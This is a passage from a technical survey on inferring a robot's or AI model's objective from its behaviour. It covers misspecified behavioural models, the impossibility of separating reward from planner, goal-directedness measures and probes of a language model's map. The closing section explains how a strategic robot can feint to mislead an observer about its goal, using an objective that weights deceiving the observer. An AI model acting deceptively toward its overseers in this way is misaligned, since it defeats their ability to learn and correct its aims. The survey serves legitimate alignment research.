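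The result depends on what "equivalent" means. Two reward functions are equivalent in the weaker sense if the same policies are optimal under both, and in the stronger sense if they also rank all other policies in the same order. The stronger sense matters to an observer who wants to know which of two imperfect plans the robot would prefer.

The optimality model isn't robust to any misspecification, even under the weaker standard. An observer who uses it always infers an objective under which the observed actions, and only those, are optimal. If the robot's actions under even one possible objective are not exactly the optimal ones, the observer will infer the wrong optimal actions when the robot has that objective. The observer can't meet the stronger standard even when the model is correct, because objectives with the same optimal policy can rank the other policies differently.

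The Boltzmann model does much better. Under the weaker standard, it tolerates any robot that takes every action with some probability and, in every state, takes the best actions most often. The probabilities don't have to follow the exponential formula. An ε-greedy robot qualifies as long as it takes the best action more often than any other. The robot with the false map doesn't qualify, because its most frequent action at position 0 is the wrong one. A short planning horizon is harmful if the robot's most frequent action isn't the best one in even a single state, and otherwise harmless.

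Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. Skalse and Abate prove this by showing that only three kinds of change to a reward function preserve its ranking of all policies: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Shaping and moving reward between outcomes don't change a Boltzmann robot's behaviour, and multiplying the rewards has the same effect on its behaviour as changing β. Any other change in behaviour therefore leads the observer to a reward function that ranks policies differently. The causal entropy model similarly tolerates only a wrong weight on the entropy bonus.

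An ε-greedy robot in the park takes the better route equally often at both junctions. A Boltzmann observer infers from this that grass is exactly three times as bad as paving, but the true ratio could be anything between two and four.

A wrong β is harmless here because the observer knows the robot's complete policy and the error changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. It was not harmless in the corridor, where the observer had seen only a few steps.

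### Small errors in behaviour, large errors in reward

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is robust to errors in the assumed discount rate or dynamics. In 2023 they expected a nearly correct discount rate to give a nearly correct objective, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this is not guaranteed.

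Skalse and Abate use a STARC metric to measure how different two reward functions are. The metric first removes any differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, including differences of scale. The distance is then 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the reward functions are unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, however small, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the true and inferred reward functions holds in every case.

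One of their simple environments shows why. A robot can go straight to an exit or pass through a side room on the way. Take any reward function, then add 900 for entering the side room and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, the two changes cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. This is potential shaping, so an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 can't tell the new reward function from the old one. But if the robot's γ is really 0.91, the new reward function makes the detour worse by 10, which may be enough to reverse the robot's choice. Larger changes to the rewards would produce a larger difference, so however close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, the observer can still infer an objective under which the wrong route is optimal.

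Errors about the dynamics have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor, on which a robot that tries to move right goes straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one objective gives 1 for each movement, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a floor with good grip, the first rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

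Even if the observer has the right discount rate and dynamics, a small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a robot with β = 1 chooses between two buttons. It presses the first 50.5 per cent of the time if that button is better by 0.02, and 49.5 per cent of the time if the second is better by the same amount. An observer whose estimate is wrong by one percentage point can therefore infer the opposite of the true objective. Skalse and Abate concede that rewards this small are unlikely, but their theorem still holds if every reward function has the same overall size, because most of that size can come from shaping, which has no effect on behaviour, and only a tiny part from rewards that do affect it.

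The theorems concern guarantees, which a single pair of reward functions can break. But few observers would seriously consider an objective that rewards a robot with 900 for entering a room and penalises it by 1,000 for leaving. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the candidates can remove such pairs. In the corridor, where the only candidates are A and B, an observer who wrongly assumes γ = 0.9 still treats a step to the left as evidence for A. The first step multiplies the odds by about 2.7 instead of 7.4, so the wrong discount rate makes the observer less confident but doesn't change the answer. However, a short list of candidates helps only if it includes the true objective. If it doesn't, the observer goes wrong.

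### Limiting the robot's loss instead of modelling its mistakes

Two papers from 2026 reach more encouraging conclusions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does without a model of how mistakes arise. The observer only needs a limit, ε, on how much reward the robot loses through them. A reward function remains a candidate if

the best possible total − the robot's total ≤ ε,

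with both totals calculated under that reward function. If there are several robots with the same objective, each with its own limit, the observer keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all the limits.

Suppose the observer has seen the robot take three steps left in the corridor. If the goal is A, the robot has lost nothing. If the goal is B, it has lost 6, because it took three steps in the wrong direction and needs three more to undo them. An observer who allows for a loss of 6 keeps both goals and avoids the false certainty of 403 to 1, but one who allows for a loss of only 4 eliminates B, the true goal. The method therefore depends on the limit, and the guarantees assume that the limits are high enough never to exclude the true reward.

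Assuming the limits are valid, the paper proves two results about how close the remaining candidate reward functions come to those that make the truly optimal policy optimal. The simpler one applies when the robots, or some mixture of them, act almost optimally. The other applies even when no robot is nearly optimal, provided their weaknesses differ enough that every seriously wrong reward function conflicts with the behaviour of at least one robot.

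The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. In one experiment, each simulated demonstrator knew about one portal and behaved as if the other 19 didn't exist, a systematic error much like the false map. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible total under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, which uses the Boltzmann model for trajectories, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. Most demonstrators in the pooled data walk past any given portal, so a method that treats common behaviour as preferred behaviour infers that portals aren't worth using.

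A reward function that gives the same number everywhere satisfies every limit, so the method also needed a rule for choosing among the remaining candidates. The researchers chose the candidate that best separated the demonstrators from a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse.

They repeated the comparison with a small language model trained to evaluate solutions to arithmetic problems. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool, such as addition, but made errors with the other four. On average, the reward inferred from limits was higher for the optimal solution than for a nearly optimal one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum entropy method.

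Villin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their bound, assuming the wrong temperature adds an error at most proportional to the expert's suboptimality. The same bound holds when the expert departs from the behavioural model in other ways. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the weights have a known maximum size.

These results are consistent with those of Skalse and Abate, because they add the assumption that the robot's mistakes lose it only a limited amount of reward, measured on a fixed scale. The 2026 papers also measure the observer's error as reward lost on such a scale, whereas a STARC metric removes the scale. With the two buttons, an observer who infers the opposite preference makes the largest possible error under the STARC metric, but acting on that inference loses only 0.02 per choice. Both descriptions are correct.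 The STARC error matters more to an observer who wants to know what the robot's objective is, and the reward lost matters more to someone who will use the inferred objective to choose actions.

The two more reassuring results also assume that the observer knows the dynamics, and neither considers a wrong discount rate, so Skalse and Abate's theorems about errors in the dynamics and discount rate still apply. The two results also don't protect an observer from a robot whose mistakes cause large losses. The detour to −3 and back doubles the length of the robot's trip to B, and an error bound proportional to that loss would allow a seriously wrong conclusion.

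In practice, the observer may not know how much reward the robot loses. The portal experiment paper suggests starting with a high limit and lowering it while checking the results, but the proofs don't cover a limit chosen this way. As with β, a developer could instead measure the loss on a known objective. However, a robot with a false map of one corridor may perform perfectly in every other, so a limit measured in one place may be too low in another.

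## Can behaviour show whether a robot is optimising, and how well?

So far the observer has assumed something about how well the robot chooses: that it is optimal, that it has a certain β, that it has a known bias, or that its mistakes lose at most a certain amount of reward. The observer needs some assumption of this kind because, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, an observer cannot infer both the robot's objective and its competence from behaviour alone.

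They call the process that turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*. A planner may optimise the reward well or badly, and it contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward function R together explain a policy π if p(R) = π. The behavioural models in the earlier sections are planners that the observer has assumed in advance.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. A policy therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that outputs π for at least one reward function remains possible.

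### Five explanations of one walk

Suppose the corridor robot steps left at every position until it reaches A. Each row of the table explains this policy perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Seeks the highest total reward | −1 for every step until the robot reaches A |
| Ignores the reward function and always outputs "left" | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for a step left, 0 for a step right |
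| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for a step left, 0 for a step right |
| Seeks the lowest total reward | 1 for every step until the robot reaches A |

Most people would choose the top row. Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs *degenerate*, because anyone can construct them from the policy alone. The bottom row is the top row with both signs reversed. It describes a robot that would gain by staying away from A but always picks the worst available plan.

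More footage can't distinguish between these explanations, since they all predict the same steps. New environments don't help either if the planner is unknown, because the proof still holds when the policy π lists what the robot does in every environment. Amin and Singh could narrow down the reward with their experiments only because they assumed that the robot acts optimally.

An observer who only wants to predict the robot can use any of the five pairs, but the choice matters if the planner changes. Suppose a developer keeps the robot's reward function but replaces its planner with software that reliably seeks the highest total reward. The robot still walks to A if the top row was true, but it now avoids A for as long as it can if the bottom row was true.

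### Why simplicity does not settle it

An observer could reject a planner that ignores its reward as contrived, and prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply with the most general measure of simplicity they know, *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

No pair that explains π can be much simpler than π itself, because a short program can turn the pair into π by running the planner on the reward function. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than π. The planner that ignores its reward is a program for π plus an instruction to disregard the input. The greedy pair needs a program for π, a few lines that assign a reward of 1 to whatever π would do, and a few more that pick the action with the highest reward. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within a few bits of the simplest possible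 explanation. Reversing the signs of a pair adds only two minus signs, so the opposite reward function is always part of an explanation about as simple as the true one.

For humans, they go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine, so a sensible planner would have to include the size of the effect for each. Suppose that a person's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a degenerate pair 1,020 and the sensible pair 1,100. A prior that halves with every extra bit would then favour the degenerate pair by 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, to 1.

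This conjecture seems much weaker for robots. If a delivery robot uses a standard route planner, the planner and its objective make a short program, which may well be the shortest description of the robot's policy. The sensible and degenerate pairs then have nearly the same length, so simplicity no longer counts against the sensible pair, but it doesn't identify it either.

The argument also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Switching between two languages changes every length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing the signs add at most c bits, and they leave the acceptable size of c to intuition. Under this assumption,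 they prove their claims about the degenerate and reversed pairs. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, and support this with evidence such as the disagreement between cultures about what is rational.

Other measures of simplicity are not obviously better. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy pair, whose planner has to run π once for every action it considers, but the paper sketches a proof that a planner able to read the reward function's source code avoids this extra running time. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not exclude the pair with zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows hybrids that use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

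### What a wrong guess could cost

Perhaps the observer could manage without knowing the objective. A developer who is building a successor to the robot, meant to serve the same objective, might look for a policy that does tolerably well under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how little this can achieve. Regret again means the shortfall from the best possible total. For any policy π,

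the largest regret of π under any reward function ≥ ½ × the largest regret of any policy under any reward function.

If there are two buttons whose rewards can each be anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2, from pressing a button that gives −1 when the other gives 1. Always pressing the same button risks that regret. Tossing a coin gives an average reward of 0 in that case, so its regret is 1, and no other rule has a lower maximum. The best the developer can guarantee is therefore a regret of at most 1, half the worst case. Watching the old robot press buttons doesn't improve this guarantee unless the developer assumes something about the robot's planner.

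### Where knowledge of the planner can come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that observing behaviour cannot establish, either about which rewards are likely or about what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about one another's aims and mistakes.

The theorem applies only to inference from the policy, and an observer of a robot may also be able to read its code. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet although Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. These two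 reward functions are opposites, yet both explain the call. If Alice were a program, its code could show which reward function was the right one. A program written to win money would estimate the chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, whereas one written to lose to Bob would estimate it from his behaviour and call if it was below a half.

Even then, the observer has to be confident that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. The engineers who wrote a route planner can usually confirm what its variables represent. A neural network has no labelled variables, so the observer has to find out what its internal states represent before the same method can work.

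### Learning the planner from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer a demonstrator's planner from data with as few assumptions as they could. They always assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. That isn't enough, because a demonstrator that consistently minimises the opposite reward also satisfies this assumption. So they also assumed either that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

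The demonstrators were twelve programs moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalised squares. Some were short-sighted, some discounted hyperbolically, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and half of the twelve also made Boltzmann errors. The observer modelled the demonstrator's planning with a neural network structured like a standard planning algorithm. When the observer knew the rewards behind 7,000 policies, it trained the network on those policies and then held it fixed while inferring the rewards behind another 1,000. When it knew no rewards, it first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together until they matched the demonstrator's behaviour.

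The score was the reward that someone would collect by planning optimally with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| What the observer does about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Starts from an optimal planner and adjusts it | 86.4 |
| Assumes a Boltzmann planner | 79.7 |
| Assumes an optimal planner | 67.0 |
| Learns it with neither known rewards nor an optimal start | 2.6 |

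The bottom row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. Without a further assumption, the inferred rewards were almost useless, but the predictions were good. When the researchers moved the walls and used each method to predict what the optimal demonstrator would do next, the method in the bottom row was right 72 per cent of the time, and the one that started from an optimal planner was right 64 per cent of the time. An observer who judged the methods by their predictions would therefore have chosen the one that revealed almost nothing useful about the objective.

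Learning the planner also lowered scores, because the network planned only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1, from 86.9 with the planner learned from known rewards. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases, but their full results are more mixed. The exact planner did better with all six demonstrators that made no random errors, including the five biased ones. However, it scored only 8.7 with the plain Boltzmann demonstrator, and it averaged 71.9 over all twelve.

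In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he could not formally define planning "in the same way" in two environments, because a single planner can contain a separate rule for each. The experiments approximated this by using one neural network for all environments, which favours simple planners. Shah had also come to think better of the Boltzmann model, though he still expected it to go wrong when mistakes are systematic. A compromise is to learn β but nothing else about the planner. Ghosal and colleagues found that learning β improved the inferred reward even when the chooser had systematic biases.

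As with β, a developer could learn a robot's planner from tasks with known objectives. The developer would still have to assume that the robot plans the same way when nobody has told it the objective, which may not be true.

### Agent or device?

An observer who can't tell which objective a robot has can still ask whether it is pursuing one at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this question into a calculation. It describes a *device* by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. A program that plays Go well is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its millions of weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

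The observer gives the two classes equal prior probability, averages the probability of the behaviour within each, and applies Bayes' rule, as with goals A and B. Suppose that each device in the corridor can detect only whether the way ahead is clear, and steps left with some fixed probability. Suppose also that each agent is heading for A or B, and steps the wrong way with some fixed probability. If all values of these probabilities are equally likely, six steps left in a row have a probability of 1/7 in both classes, so the observer still considers an agent and a device equally likely. Now someone puts the robot down at −12, on the far side of A, and it walks six steps right to A. A device that detects only a clear way ahead would be as likely to step left there as before, so the odds become about 460 to 1 in favour of an agent.

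Orseau and colleagues did the same for a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices responded to the cell in front and to their own last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. Their agents were ε-greedy and headed for one of the balloons.

| What the triangle did | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 100 million to 1 |
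| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device, by more than 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it was longer, its balloon was harder to reach, and no simple reactive rule would have led there. Under this method, a robot can therefore clearly be an agent without being a good one. The result for random movement is less informative, because neither class explained the movement well and Bayes' rule has to divide the probability between them.

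On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned away to a different one. When the observer assumed that agents cannot change goals, it concluded that the triangle was a device, with odds of about 10¹² to 1. When it assumed that they can, it concluded that the triangle was an agent, with odds of about 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1.

A device is much like the planner that ignores its reward, since both are rules for acting that don't use an objective. The calculation avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem only because it allows few kinds of device and just four goals. If a device could be any program, one device would consist of a planner, a goal and code to run the planner on the goal. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device would then lengthen the description by at most the length of that extra code, so the evidence could never favour an agent by more than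 a fixed factor. They suggest penalising slow programs as well as long ones, and they present the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's prior knowledge.

### How much does a goal help to predict the robot?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two classes with a score. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, measures how much better one can predict a robot's actions by supposing that it pursues a given reward function than by guessing at random:

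MEG = the maximum over β of the average of Σ [log P_β(action | state) − log(1 / number of actions)].

P_β is the causal entropy version of the Boltzmann model. The average is over the robot's actual behaviour, and the sum is over its decisions. Because the observer picks the β that gives the best predictions, doubling all the rewards does not change the score.

In their example, a mouse can go towards some cheese, for a reward of 1, or away from it, for a reward of −1. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The rewards differ by 2, like the action values in the corridor, so the best β is again log 2, or 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's choices under this model is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a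 choice between two actions, and one that chooses each direction half the time scores 0.

A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because MEG allows β to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score, but for simplicity they don't use it. The score therefore measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results with the cheese are an accident, but not whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding the cheese.

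When the reward function is unknown, the observer takes the highest score over a class of candidate reward functions. If the candidates can reward the robot's own actions, the greedy degenerate pair is possible again, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore not be very informative. They restrict the candidates to rewards for chosen outcomes, such as where the robot ends up, but a robot that pursues an outcome nobody thought to include may then score close to zero.

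MEG does not measure how well a robot performs, either. In a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to several and computed the optimal policy for each size. The optimal policy's score for the true reward function fell as the goal grew. When many policies do well at an easy task, success is weak evidence that the robot was optimising. Scores also depend on which situations the robot encounters, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if a single different move at the start sends them to different parts of the environment.

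Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute. It takes the probability that optimising a random reward function would produce the robot's policy, and divides it by the probability that drawing a policy at random would produce it. A classifier estimates this ratio from policies generated in each way. In random environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy sometimes kept the robot in the same state, which optimised policies did less often.

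### Would the robot act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. On that basis, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, and so could be mistaken for an agent with that goal. They also object that where few behaviours are possible, as with a single choice between left and right, the behaviour can already be described so briefly that attributing a goal can't shorten the description. The six steps along the corridor were a similar case.

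"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose that a mouse on ice reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side, and that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and lets the mouse find this out, the two chances of success swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will switch to the left. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

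The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, and this condition determines whether many robots count as agents. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished policy, which no longer learns, generally does not. An observer who tests only the finished robot may therefore find no agent, even though a reward shaped its behaviour throughout training.

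The test is stronger evidence than a single record of behaviour because it excludes every fixed rule that ignores consequences. The theorem still applies, because a planner that ignores its reward could store one policy for each environment, and a mouse that always avoids the cheese would adapt as quickly as one that seeks it.

### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such method can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They replace the cheese in the mouse's grid with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every policy then has the same result, so random movement is indistinguishable from determined pursuit. They also ask how an observer could distinguish the goal of eating this piece of cheese from the goals of eating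 any cheese, eating it later or no longer being hungry. If two mice each respond to what the other does, the diagrams behind MEG contain loops, and the game-theoretic methods that can handle loops quickly require too much computation to be practical.

The black hole example is only a limited objection. MEG gives every policy there a score of zero, and MacDermott and colleagues describe a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. Orseau and colleagues never claimed to measure anything independent of the observer. The question of which cheese is the goal is harder to answer. An experimenter can separate any two goals that recommend different actions somewhere, for instance by replacing the old piece of cheese with a fresh one, but only after thinking of the distinction.

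Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers trained to identify the task from a network's weights did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger systems, where researchers usually examine a network's activity while it works rather than its raw weights. Xu and Rivera examined this activity in the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained versions of the model with feedback on every word fragment in an answer, on ten fragments, or on only one, and a classifier could tell the versions apart even on a dataset it had not seen. But the classifier detected how sparse the feedback was, and treating sparse feedback as a sign of goals is a further inference.

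Rajcic and Søgaard would rather place systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch how their behaviour develops, without first trying to define their goals. They accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate.

### Comparing a model's actions with its own map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They gave the model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a complete text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time.

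The model chose the optimal move 97 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79 per cent of the time on 15 by 15 grids. It made no mistakes on grids without walls, but only 67 per cent of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model's errors therefore depended on how hard the task was and not on the particular layout.

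One kind of error was systematic. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time. An observer using IRL would probably conclude that collecting the key is rewarded. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrides the goal it was given. Behaviour doesn't show whether such an association belongs in the reward function or in the planner.

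The researchers then trained *probes*, small networks that read the language model's internal activity, to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. The probes identified about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly. On average they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they were much less accurate about walls. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right in the reconstructed one, with a range of 37 to 88 per cent depending on the kind of grid. The model may often have been heading for the right goal using a false map, like the corridor robot.

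One reason for caution is that the reconstructed maps explain the model's behaviour less well than the real ones do. Overall, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on the reconstructed maps, compared with about 87 per cent on the real ones. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing an imprecise position into a single square, and the fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares. The other reason is that some moves will have been optimal on the reconstructed maps by chance, since in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal.

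The other reason is that a probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the map, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's moves only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. It had no effect when they altered single layers at the places where the probes had read the map. So the experiments have not yet shown that the model chooses its moves using the map that the probes found.

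## How can a robot that anticipates its observer mislead it?

A *literal observer* interprets a robot's actions as if the robot would act the same way unobserved. A *strategic robot* anticipates its observer and chooses its actions partly for their effect on the observer's beliefs, either to reveal its objective or to conceal it.

Suppose the corridor robot is heading for B but first takes three steps left. A literal observer with β = 1 then gives B a probability of 0.0025. The robot needs nine more steps to reach B, so the trip takes twelve steps instead of six, and the feint reduces its reward by 6. That could be worthwhile if, for instance, a guard is about to lock whichever goal the robot seems to be heading for.

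Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, suggest that such a robot could seek a high total of

(1 − ω) × task reward + ω × deception,

where "deception" measures how wrong or unsure the observer is, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much this matters to the robot. A robot that maximises this sum may be choosing perfectly well, but its objective includes the observer's beliefs, and an observer whose only candidates are A and B has left that objective out. Judged by the objective of reaching B, each step to the left is a mistake. The robot with the false map made the same three mistakes, but only because its map happened to be wrong there. A strategic robot can choose when and where to make them.

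### Moving to make the goal clear

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, studied robots that use this ability to help. They call a motion *predictable* if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The two can conflict. When a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, the straight path is predictable, but for most of the way the hand could be heading for either bottle. If the hand swings away from the other bottle, it travels further but an observer can identify its goal sooner.

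Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into a calculation. They assume an observer who compares the goals by how wasteful the path so far would be for each:

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(path) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]).

Here S is the start, Q is the robot's current position, C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching goal G from a given position. The bracket is the extra cost of reaching G via the observed path. The formula is the Boltzmann model for whole trajectories with β = 1, simplified to consider only the best continuation. When the corridor robot is at −3, the extra cost is 0 for A and 6 for B, so the odds are again 403 to 1 in favour of A.

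The legibility of a path ξ is the average probability that this observer gives to the true goal G* during the motion:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger for earlier moments, for instance the time remaining, T − t.

The corridor is too narrow to show the difference, so imagine a robot at one end of a hall. Goals A and B are both four squares ahead, with A two squares to the left and B two squares to the right. Each step has a cost of 1. A robot bound for B can go ahead first and then right, or right first and then ahead, and needs six steps either way. If it goes ahead first, the observer considers A and B equally likely for four steps, and the legibility of the path is 0.53. If it goes right first, the observer gives B a probability of 0.88 after one step and 0.98 after two, and the legibility is 0.95. The more legible route has no extra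 cost here, whereas for the robot arm every departure from the straight line adds to the cost.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether the distinction matters in practice by having 432 people online watch a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. The average score was 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the predictable one, a significant but small effect. Others rated how well the motion matched their expectations. They rated the predictable path higher for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When five more people were asked how they expected HERB to reach, each described a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to push against that object for support.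 A robot can't reliably plan a legible path if it doesn't know which paths its observer considers efficient.

Exaggeration also helps only up to a point, which the formula does not capture. With two goals, a path always scores higher if it swings out a little further, however odd it becomes. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, Dragan and Srinivasa capped the cost of the dot's path at different levels. Legibility rose with the cap until it reached 40, then stopped rising. They then showed 90 people the first half of a path. Those who saw the path with a cap of 320 were less confident about the goal than those who saw the path with a cap of 40, and were much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. Evidently, people can consider another goal when the robot's behaviour fits the existing ones badly.

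Within that limit, legible motion seems useful. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance when people and a robot worked on a task together, and made people trust the robot more. But even a helpful robot can mislead an observer who wants to know more than its destination. Someone who uses IRL to infer how the arm trades off speed against distance from objects will probably conclude that its objective penalises being near the other bottle, when the arm swung away only to show which bottle it was reaching for.

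### When an observer mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour, or the reverse

An observer could avoid this error by assuming that the robot is trying to teach, but that assumption can also be wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which mistake is worse. In their setting, a person demonstrates and a robot observes. A *literal* demonstrator just pursues the objective, while a *pedagogic* one chooses actions that will teach the objective to a literal observer.

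In their example, the observer wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it isn't, both kinds of demonstrator keep to the pavement. If it is, a literal demonstrator is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic one always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the observer initially considers both rules equally likely and then sees the demonstrator use the pavement. A literal observer, who assumes the demonstrator is literal, concludes that there is a two-thirds probability that walking on the grass is forbidden. An observer who assumes the demonstrator is pedagogic is certain that it is forbidden, since a pedagogic demonstrator would have crossed the grass if that were allowed.

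A literal observer watching a teacher reaches the right conclusion with more doubt than necessary, but an observer who expects teaching becomes certain of something false if the demonstrator is literal and only happened to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that the costs are never the other way round in any task where demonstrator and observer share the same payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the combinations are:

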